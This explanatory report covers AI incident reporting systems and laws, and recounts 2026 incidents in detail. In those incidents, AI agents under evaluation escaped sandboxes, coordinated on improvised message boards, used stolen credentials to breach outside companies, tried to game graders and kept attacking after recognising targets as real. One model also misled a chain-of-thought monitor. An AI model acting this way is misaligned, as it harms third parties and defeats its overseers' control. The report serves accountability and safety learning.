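# Incident reporting and learning from early failures in frontier AI development

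## What is an AI incident report for?

An AI incident report is an account of an event in which an AI system caused harm or came close to causing it. The report goes to a body that can act on it, usually a government agency, and may come from the company that built the system, one of its employees, a customer, or an outside researcher who found the problem while testing. Airlines, nuclear plants, hospitals and drug makers have filed reports of this kind for decades, but the practice is new in AI. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found that as of July 2025 only China and the European Union required incident reporting for general-purpose AI (models that can do many kinds of task, such as those behind chatbots). California and New York have since passed laws aimed at frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or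 near the highest level of capability.

Incident reports can serve four purposes. They can alert people who have to act immediately, such as the operator of a network breached by an AI agent (a model that uses tools to take actions, like running code). They can teach other developers how to avoid the same failure. They can help a regulator or court hold someone responsible. A large collection of reports also gives policymakers evidence about which harms occur and how often.

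A single incident report rarely works well as an alert, a lesson and a means of holding people accountable. An alert has to go out within hours, before anybody knows the cause. A lesson has to explain the cause, which may take weeks to find, and it depends on candor from the people who made the mistakes. Those people are less candid when they expect to be named, but accountability requires naming them.

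In cybersecurity, a company that suffers a data breach often hires forensic investigators through an outside law firm, because a court may then treat their findings as confidential. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on 69 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and others. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half told them as standard practice not to write one. One investigator said that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, since "we would have to document all the screw ups". Lawyers also shape what investigators do write, and one lawyer gave the guideline "no adjectives, no adverbs". Several lawyers said they were least likely to want a report when the client's security had been very poor, so the breaches that others could learn the most from may be the least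 documented.

Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews cannot establish how common these habits are across all breaches. But the incentive behind these habits also exists outside data breaches. Sean McGregor, who started the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures, described the same conflict for AI in a May 2026 talk. Companies need to catalog their accidents and malfunctions to make better products, but safety data also bears on product liability, which makes collecting it politically hard (McGregor 2026, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*).

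Accountability may still be a worthwhile goal of reporting. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari of US state laws that require companies to report data breaches to the state attorney general. Consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average, possibly because the laws deterred careless practices. Wei and Heim conclude that a single system seldom achieves both learning and accountability, and that a government wanting both may have to build two. In American aviation, for example, airlines must report certain accidents to the regulator, while NASA, which has no power over airlines, runs a separate voluntary program that collects confidential accounts of errors and close calls.

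### Sharing, reporting and response

People often use "incident reporting" for any flow of information about AI failures, but the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates three activities. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

*Information sharing* is the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. It depends on trust and usually happens before anything has gone wrong. *Incident reporting* is the formal, one-way notification of a designated authority after an event that meets set criteria, and is generally required by a law, regulation or agreement. *Incident response* is the work of containing the damage and recovering from it in real time, done mostly by the developer's own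 technical, legal and security staff.

Suppose an agent under test gets out of its sandbox, an isolated computer environment meant to keep it from affecting outside systems, and copies passwords from another firm. The developer responds to the incident by cutting the agent's network access and helping the firm change its passwords. It reports the incident by notifying a state agency. It shares information about the incident by telling rival developers which weakness in the sandbox the agent used, so that they can check their own.

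The Frontier Model Forum draws two practical conclusions from this distinction, and both are hard to dispute. A law that requires companies to report incidents does not give the receiving agency any staff to act on the reports. And if companies must finish a root-cause analysis (an inquiry into the conditions behind an incident, not just the last error before it) by the reporting deadline, their reports will be either unreliable or late.

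Its advice on near misses is more debatable. The Forum holds that voluntary sharing generally suits them better than mandatory reporting, because broad mandates would make serious cases harder to spot and discourage companies from talking to each other. The companies that would have to file those reports are the Forum's own members. Under a March 2025 agreement, they already share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities with each other in a pilot, but the Forum is still exploring how to share with governments. If a near miss is shared only this way, six companies can learn from it while everyone else remains unaware. By contrast, Dixon and Frase, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, want mandatory reporting of all incidents, including near misses, according to Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) in *Open Problems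 in AI Incident Governance*.

### Incidents, hazards, near misses and accidents

A hazard is a condition that makes harm possible, such as a model's ability to write working attack code. Wei and Heim call it a "situation" once the hazard meets an environment where it can do damage, for example when that model is opened to the public. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, either because a safeguard worked or because of luck. Wei and Heim use "incident" for near misses and actual harm, and "issue" for hazards and situations, which are conditions rather than events.

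"Accident" fits AI less well than "incident" because it usually implies that nobody intended the harm, and a good deal of AI harm is deliberate, such as fraud with a cloned voice. McGregor recalled that "accidents", "failures" and "malfunctions" were all inadequate names for the database's entries for that reason. Aviation databases reserve "accident" for events with serious damage or casualties and use "incident" for lesser events that expose a weakness, whereas an AI incident can be as serious as any accident.

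Definitions of an AI incident differ mainly in whether they include events that could have caused harm but didn't. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose definitions many governments borrow, counts an event as an incident only if an AI system's development, use or malfunction directly or indirectly harms health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* classifies potential dangers as "AI hazards", so a near miss is a hazard rather than an incident.

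The AI Incident Database includes some near misses. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) instruct editors to accept an event as "near harm" only when something independent of the AI system prevented the injury. An event usually does not qualify if a built-in safeguard worked as designed. The database has a separate category, "issues", for harm that has not yet occurred or been detected. The table applies both sets of definitions to four cases.

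| Event | OECD | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers show that small changes to a street sign fool image-recognition software | Hazard | Issue |
| A robot moves dangerously, detects the fault and shuts itself down | Hazard | Usually not an incident |
| A robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power | Hazard | Incident (near harm) |
| A robot injures a worker | Incident | Incident |

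A public archive of harms has good reason to exclude cases where a safeguard worked, such as a robot that stops itself before hurting someone, since otherwise every request that a chatbot rightly refused might qualify. But a developer that excludes these cases loses useful information. If an agent got past three safeguards before an automatic shutdown stopped it, the developer can learn at least as much from those three failures as it could if the shutdown had failed too.

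### Seven choices in designing a reporting system

Most arguments about AI incident reporting concern a few design choices. Wei and Heim identified seven such choices from the safety literature and used them to compare reporting systems in nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation, pharmaceuticals, rail and dams.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Goal | Learning from failures, or holding someone to account for them |
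| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, employees, companies or outside testers may report to a company, a private database, a regulator, or an agency without regulatory powers |
| Type of incident | Safety (the system harms people or things outside it), rights (it violates someone's legal or human rights), or security (an outsider exploits the system) |
| How close the event came to harm | Hazard, situation, near miss, or actual harm |
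| Compulsion | Voluntary, or mandatory by law |
| Who knows the reporter's identity | Open, confidential, or anonymous |
| What the recipient does next | Share the information, disclose it, carry out an audit, or take regulatory action |

Whether a reporting system is meant for learning or accountability constrains most of its other design choices. A system for learning tends to be voluntary, protect the reporter, encourage reports of near misses and be run by an agency that cannot punish anyone, while one for accountability tends to be mandatory, cover serious harm and be run by a regulator. Problems arise when a designer mixes the two without noticing, for example by inviting companies to volunteer their mistakes to the agency that can fine them.

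Proposals for AI incident reporting have often skipped these decisions. Of 30 articles and reports that Wei and Heim examined, only three addressed all seven. Twenty-one did not address whether reporters could remain anonymous, 18 did not settle whether reporting would be mandatory, and 14 did not address what would happen after a report arrived.

The framework is weak for frontier AI because it largely sets security incidents aside. Wei and Heim reason that security protects an AI system from outsiders while safety protects outsiders from the system, though they accept that the two kinds of incident can occur together. If an agent breaks into another company's network, for example, that is a safety failure for its developer and a security breach for the other company, and the two companies may have to report the same event to different authorities.

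### The public databases

Volunteers and researchers began collecting AI incidents well before governments did. The AI Incident Database grew out of a spreadsheet in 2018 and was modeled on aviation's shared accident records. Anyone can submit a report, and human editors review it. In this database, a report is a source document, typically a news article, and several reports may describe one incident. In March 2025 the database held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. By May 2026, McGregor put the number of reports at 6,173. The editors do not judge whether an allegation is true. They have had to match new reports to existing incidents by hand, and *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a bottleneck as submissions grow.

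Three other collections are widely used. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, launched in 2023, automatically searches world news and classifies what it finds. The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository takes public submissions and uses a looser definition that includes potential harm. The AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology sorts incidents by cause and type of harm, using categories researchers first drew up for AI risks in general.

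All of this relies mainly on what journalists and other outsiders can see, which limits what anyone can learn from it. One early entry in the AI Incident Database concerns an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey, where a robot punctured a can of bear repellent and 24 workers went to hospital. The entry gives the place, the casualties and the immediate event. An engineer who wanted to prevent a repeat would need details that a reporter outside the warehouse can seldom get, such as what the robot's sensors recorded, how the warehouse stored pressurized cans, and whether anyone had seen a similar puncture before.

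The database's editors have tried to fill the gap by collecting responses from the companies involved. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) reports that only 5.8% of new incidents have had a response since that effort began, even though a public acknowledgment is enough to count as one. The paper also describes an exception, the first crash in which a self-driving vehicle killed a pedestrian. Carl Macrae, a researcher, identified 24 sources of risk behind that crash, ranging from the technology to the company's organization and culture. He could do this because transport investigators had published detailed reports on the crash, but most AI incidents get no such investigation.

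The databases are more useful for the fourth purpose, evidence for policymakers, but their counts need careful interpretation. The sample depends on what the press covers and on a handful of very active submitters, most of them current or former editors. A rising count may also reflect only wider use. McGregor gives the example of self-driving cars, which are spreading while becoming safer per mile driven. To tell whether a technology is getting more dangerous, an analyst needs a count of harms and a measure of exposure, such as miles driven, which is missing from news reports. Richards and colleagues used the records to study who responds after a failure. They found that many incidents drew little or no formal response even though a large technology company had both built and deployed the system.

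### Failures before release

Incident records based on press reports depend on someone outside the developer noticing that something went wrong. Frontier developers use their most capable models internally before releasing them, both for testing and for the company's own work. If a model fails at that stage, there is no customer or victim outside the company to report it.

Wei and Heim deliberately did not tie their definition of an incident to a model's release, because some dangers exist as soon as the model does. A model might copy itself to other computers during training, or harm an employee during a test. Several earlier proposals counted only events after release. The OECD's definition covers development, but only if harm results, so it excludes an escape attempt that the sandbox contained. The AI Incident Database relies on public documents, so a failure that the developer never discloses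 will not appear in it.

A developer can't assume that its own software will catch every incident. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of faults in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Those services had customers who could report problems, but an internal model has only the staff who work with it, and they may be few.

Such a failure occasionally reaches systems outside the company. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. When a failure stays inside the company, the developer holds the logs, decides whether the event counts as an incident, and, unless a law requires it to report, decides whether to tell anyone else.

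## What were the first serious failures, and what warnings came before them?

The July 2026 incident developed inside OpenAI for about two months before agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI published a technical report on it on August 26, 2026, the same day as an outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices analyzing about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. Their inquiry dealt almost entirely with July 7 to 13, so the account of what OpenAI's staff saw in May and June comes from OpenAI.

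### The warnings inside OpenAI

In May, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. OpenAI meant many of the agents to work alone and without internet access, but they could still install software from Artifactory, an internal package store that many agents shared.

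Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. On May 8, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it couldn't open. It tried to break into Artifactory to reach the internet and failed, but it left a file behind. On May 12, an agent that was missing a different file left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and Artifactory gradually turned into a message board. By May 26, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, partly with the help of tips on the board.

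On the same day, agents with controlled internet access found six Hugging Face users' login tokens exposed online. They used tokens from this set to create a repository and a relay on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI has no evidence connecting this episode to the July intrusion, but agents were already using strangers' credentials on an outside service in May.

An internal team saw part of what was happening as early as late May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account for general readers. The team observed instances of disallowed internet access and an agent using the message board. Neither document identifies the team or anyone it told.

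Meanwhile, training continued. OpenAI later examined a training run that contributed to the model chiefly responsible for the July 2026 incident. During that run, agents probed their surroundings in forbidden ways more and more often, and training sometimes rewarded them for it. One agent, told to rebuild a piece of software without seeing the original, found a way to copy the original and earned a high score. If someone had stopped the training in May to examine the message board, the model that OpenAI tested in July might have been less inclined to build one.

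On June 26, agents obtained administrator rights over Artifactory. They were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. The next day, a security monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scanning to the ExploitGym run and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not have to stop. OpenAI does not explain why. Scanning a network is normal in a hacking test, so the staff may have thought it was part of the test.

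The agents' traffic crashed Artifactory late on July 4. Another alert followed on July 5, and this time responders found an unauthorized user account and other signs of a takeover with administrator rights. OpenAI opened a security incident, took Artifactory offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw they had used. On July 6, it reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. The rebuilt system started empty, so the message board disappeared as a side effect. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7.

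The takeover of Artifactory was a precursor, an event that completes some of the steps of a possible accident and leaves fewer safeguards to prevent the harm. Agents had coordinated with each other, bypassed the limits on their network access and taken control of a shared system. OpenAI repaired the system, then gave the same internal model the same test, which still included impossible tasks. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for the July 5 response did not know about the message board, which responders had identified eight days earlier, or how much the agents' communication mattered.

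### The intrusion and its discovery

Agents reached the internet again a few minutes after midnight UTC on July 8, through flaws the repair had not covered. They set up new message boards that day, and more than 50 agents were posting on the main one within a few hours of its first message. On July 10, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and posted them for the others.

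The break-in began on July 11. Agents used the credentials and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software to make its servers disclose secrets, and then to run commands on those servers. In under 13 hours they went from running code in one server process to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They eventually ran code on 41 of the processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face shut them out on July 13 and disclosed the intrusion on July 16.

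OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. By then the agents had turned back to OpenAI's systems. A monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on July 19, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. Between those times, agents read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator control of a research cluster.

The two companies traced the incident to OpenAI by comparing their evidence. On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. It had also found the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server while investigating. OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21.

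### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board between July 8 and 13, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal research model. The rest ran on OpenAI's commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol, without the filters that normally block hacking.

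OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents stuck on these impossible tasks looked for a way to cheat, and within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flags without carrying out an attack. They could have passed by submitting those flags, but they had read the published ExploitGym paper and concluded from it that the grader would also check how they had obtained them. They spent days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI's version of the test didn't include, and that effort led to the attack on Hugging Face.

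To find out why agents joined, Wijk and colleagues looked at 100 that did so during the hour when the most agents joined. They sorted the reasons that appeared in each agent's chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it acts. Most of the chains of thought included several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
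| Solutions to tasks, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These numbers are approximate because GPT-5.6 Sol did the sorting, and Wijk and colleagues had no time to check it in detail. They found that the model made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. The count of 1,200 agents is more reliable, because a simple text search of the records found 1,196 transcripts.

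The agents' reasoning often shows that they recognized the attack as off limits. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A few agents refused to take part, but most continued. OpenAI describes an agent that held back from running unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated the post as authorization and proceeded.

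OpenAI's first announcement, on July 21, gave a somewhat different picture. It described models "hyperfocused on finding a solution" that broke into Hugging Face to get test answers from its database (OpenAI, 2026). Wijk and colleagues later estimated that about 60% of the sampled agents were mainly trying to understand the grader, and about 30% were mainly trying to get solutions or other agents' records. OpenAI had labeled its findings preliminary, and an early report can be useful even when it gets the motive partly wrong. The announcement also credited OpenAI's security team with discovering the activity. It mentioned neither the alert of June 27 nor the security incident of July 5, so readers could not tell that staff had already seen and investigated earlier stages of the same behavior.

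### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", a term for a limited failure that shows a larger one is possible and leaves time to act. The company shut down the internal model behind the intrusion and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

The evaluations had run without the safeguards OpenAI applies to its products, to measure the most the models could do. That made the sandbox the main barrier. OpenAI is now moving high-risk tests into better isolated sandboxes with two separate layers of network controls, so that a flaw in one shared service no longer opens a path to the internet.

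OpenAI is also extending its monitoring of models' chain of thought. Before July it monitored many frontier training runs and most internal coding work, but not these evaluations. It now requires monitoring in all reinforcement learning and evaluations where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. In training, OpenAI is rewarding agents for recognizing a broken task or stopping safely, and teaching them to distrust unauthorized instructions.

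The change most relevant to the missed warnings is that OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is a false alarm. On June 27 the default was to continue, and the run went on because the staff saw no need to stop it. How much the rule helps will depend on which alerts count as severe. In August, OpenAI was still developing its severity levels and its rules on which teams must respond and who may approve a restart.

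OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. This test favors the monitors, because OpenAI already knew what behavior to look for and had improved its monitoring accordingly. Anthropic's experience with similar monitors was less encouraging.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on July 23 and covered 141,006 test runs. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day, and by the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organizations. It notified the organizations on July 27 and went public on July 30. The two organizations it had been able to reach had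 not noticed anything.

In August, while gathering records for an independent review METR was preparing, Anthropic found a set of transcripts that the earlier search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts from many kinds of training and testing and found no other case as serious, according to its September 2026 assessment (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*).

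All four incidents happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside firm, Irregular. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it with access. Claude, unlike OpenAI's agents, therefore didn't have to break out of anything.

| Model | What it did | What it did when the target appeared real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic had not studied this case in depth by September |
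| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of data | Recognized that the company was real and continued, in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's systems | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
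| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped |

In July, Anthropic considered these cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, because Claude had been told that nothing it could reach was real. It withdrew that reading in September, after rerunning Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript with edited evidence to see whether its actions would change. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change what it did. Only unambiguous proof made it stop. When Anthropic reran the internal research model in the same way, that model usually continued the attack, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

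Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. It also admitted that it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs from what Claude wrote. Rerunning a model with altered evidence is a better test than reading its stated reasons, though Anthropic was still judging its own models. It found no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide evidence in any of the four cases.

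The Mythos 5 case is a problem for chain-of-thought monitoring, which OpenAI increasingly relies on. Anthropic tested new chain-of-thought monitors on its three main incidents. They caught two but missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated misled the monitor as well. A separate set of monitors, designed to block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught these behaviors.

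### Meta, Google and the UK's tests

Meta's case became public through the press. *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (Mann) cited people familiar with the matter, one of whom said that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model had breached another company and changed that company's internal systems. Meta confirmed the hack on August 5, according to *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Reuters, 2026). In a statement carried by CNN and reproduced in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026), a Meta spokesperson blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular.

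Models from two frontier developers broke into real companies during tests that involved the same supplier. A supplier that works for several developers can pass the same weakness on to all of them, and a developer that reads only its own logs will not see the pattern. In an August letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called such misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and argued for federal testing standards and disclosure requirements.

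Google confirmed a similar case in September. The Indian Express (2026) reported it in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*.

On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported another incident, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had given the model internet access on purpose. Closing an accidental connection would therefore not have prevented the incident.

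Only Anthropic's four cases clearly came to light because another company had disclosed its own. OpenAI's announcement led directly to the discovery of three, and the fourth turned up during preparations for the outside review that followed.

### The 44 incidents in METR's catalog

Smaller failures of the same kind had been recorded before July. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, was a pilot assessment of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. For the report, METR compiled *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalog of 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention.

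METR found 18 of the cases in its own tests of models that the companies had shared with it. Another 24 came from public documents, and companies shared two anonymously. METR scored each case on overreach (how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection). Twenty-five cases involved both, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review.

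The catalog can't show how often agents misbehave. METR chose the most interesting cases from its own tests, where it had found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating. Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from the reports Anthropic publishes with its new models. That share may reflect how much Anthropic discloses as much as how its models behave.

No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the record of its actions in any of the 44 cases. METR concluded that routine monitoring could catch all 44 cases if companies applied it. In July, OpenAI was not applying its chain-of-thought monitors to the evaluations that went wrong.

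METR also warned that companies might have failed to report or notice much more severe incidents. At least one incident had gone unnoticed. Claude Opus 4.6's January break-in happened before METR's assessment period opened on February 16, but Anthropic did not find it until August. The message board at OpenAI appeared after that period closed on March 16. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argued for assessing whole companies periodically instead of examining a single model when it goes public. OpenAI never intended to release the model behind most of the July 2026 incident, so an assessment tied to public release would not have covered it.

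### Why nobody joined the signals

By July 7, people at OpenAI had seen the message board, the unauthorized internet access and the takeover of Artifactory. But this knowledge may have been split among a research or engineering group, the on-call responders and the leaders of the July 5 response, with each knowing a different part. OpenAI acknowledges that weaknesses in how it escalated early signs of misbehavior contributed to the incident. It writes in its summary that some of those signs "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the technical report, published the same day, it writes "could have".

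Part of the explanation is probably that no one team was clearly responsible for the events. OpenAI notes that agents' behavior can fall between the usual categories of safety and security incidents, and that recognizing it may take several kinds of specialist. On July 5 the responders found the flaw and closed it, as a security team normally would after a break-in by a human. But unlike a human intruder, the agents had been trained and given their tasks by OpenAI, which could also have asked why they were trying to get out. The evidence survived because OpenAI had preserved the old system's storage before rebuilding it.

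The information was also split between companies. From July 13 to 20, Hugging Face had traces of the attack and OpenAI had the agents, but their contact on July 17 did not reveal the connection. Anthropic's early incidents could not serve as warnings, because neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the tests had internet access. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have an agreement to share information, but they can only share what they have found.

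Outsiders suspected some of this before OpenAI confirmed it. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding details within days and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions on July 23. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported alleged weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI's August account confirmed that suspicion, at least for the evaluations involved. Other inferences remain unproven. In an online discussion of the *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, one reader compared the outside inquiry to an earlier one they considered a cover-up. Another pointed out that OpenAI had twice invited the investigators back to see more data, and wondered whether the company was mostly protecting research secrets.

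It is still unclear who else at OpenAI knew about the message board before July. OpenAI's statement that leaders were unaware of it covers only those responsible for detecting and responding to the July 5 incident. Several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models had been building improvised message boards since at least May, but that does not establish when the researchers found out. The agreed scope of the outside inquiry excluded OpenAI's handling of the warnings, and the investigators saw only one transcript from before July 6.

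## Which failures must be reported, and is the threshold too high?

The California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which would have received the report, said OpenAI had no legal duty to report the July 2026 incident. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, told a legislative hearing on August 10, 2026 that the incident "did not meet the threshold" (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Mission Local).

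Snow used "threshold" to mean the condition that makes an event reportable under the law. If legislators set it too high, officials learn about serious failures only when a company or journalist chooses to publish them. If it is too low, officials may miss the serious reports among thousands of trivial ones.

### What each law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report any "critical safety incident". The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), counts four kinds of event:

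- Weights: someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- Catastrophe: harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- Loss of control: the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- Deception: a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

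A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

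New York and Illinois have adopted the same four-part definition. New York did so in the State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act before it took effect. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as the third state law built on one template.

Two articles of the EU's AI Act require reports of "serious incidents". Article 73 covers high-risk systems, meaning AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring or medical devices. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the definition of a serious incident depends mainly on harm that has already happened. An incident qualifies if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure,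 a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

In China, AI companies' reporting duties come largely from general cybersecurity rules. Measures in force since November 2025 require network operators to report larger cybersecurity incidents within hours, whether or not AI was involved. China's 2023 rules on generative AI also require providers to report illegal content they discover.

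| Law | Trigger | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Confidentiality | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (from December 2027) | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | Provider of the system | National authority where it happened | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | Authorities must protect trade secrets | Set by member states |
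| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice (in force) | Serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Provider of the model | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Act: without undue delay. Code: 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Authorities must protect trade secrets | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
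| California SB 53 (in force) | Critical safety incident | Frontier developer | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Exempt from public records requests | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Same as California | Frontier developer | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Exempt from public records requests | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
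| Illinois SB 315 (signed July 2026) | Same as California | Frontier developer | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Exempt from public records requests | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| China, cybersecurity incident measures (in force) | Larger cybersecurity incidents | Network operator | Provincial internet regulator; sector regulator and police for critical infrastructure | 4 hours; 1 hour for critical infrastructure | Officials must protect trade secrets and personal data | Fines under the Cybersecurity Law |

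In all three states, a report about imminent danger to life goes to an authority that can act on it, such as the police. The Illinois penalties come from the Senate-passed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. After the signing, Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) confirmed the 72-hour deadline and the two recipients.

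The states differ in when the reporting period starts. California gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident. In New York and Illinois, the 72-hour period starts once the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that one has occurred, so the developer can't gain time by delaying its conclusion.

All three states require every frontier developer to report, but their fines apply only to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A well-funded laboratory with no products to sell has the same duty as OpenAI but faces no fine under these provisions if it fails to report.

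In the EU, Article 73 of the AI Act, which requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems, does not yet apply. The EU postponed it through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments published on July 24, 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*. It will now apply from December 2, 2027 for most high-risk systems and from August 2, 2028 for those that are part of regulated products, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. The European Commission's guidance on Article 73 is still the draft that A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* described in October 2025.

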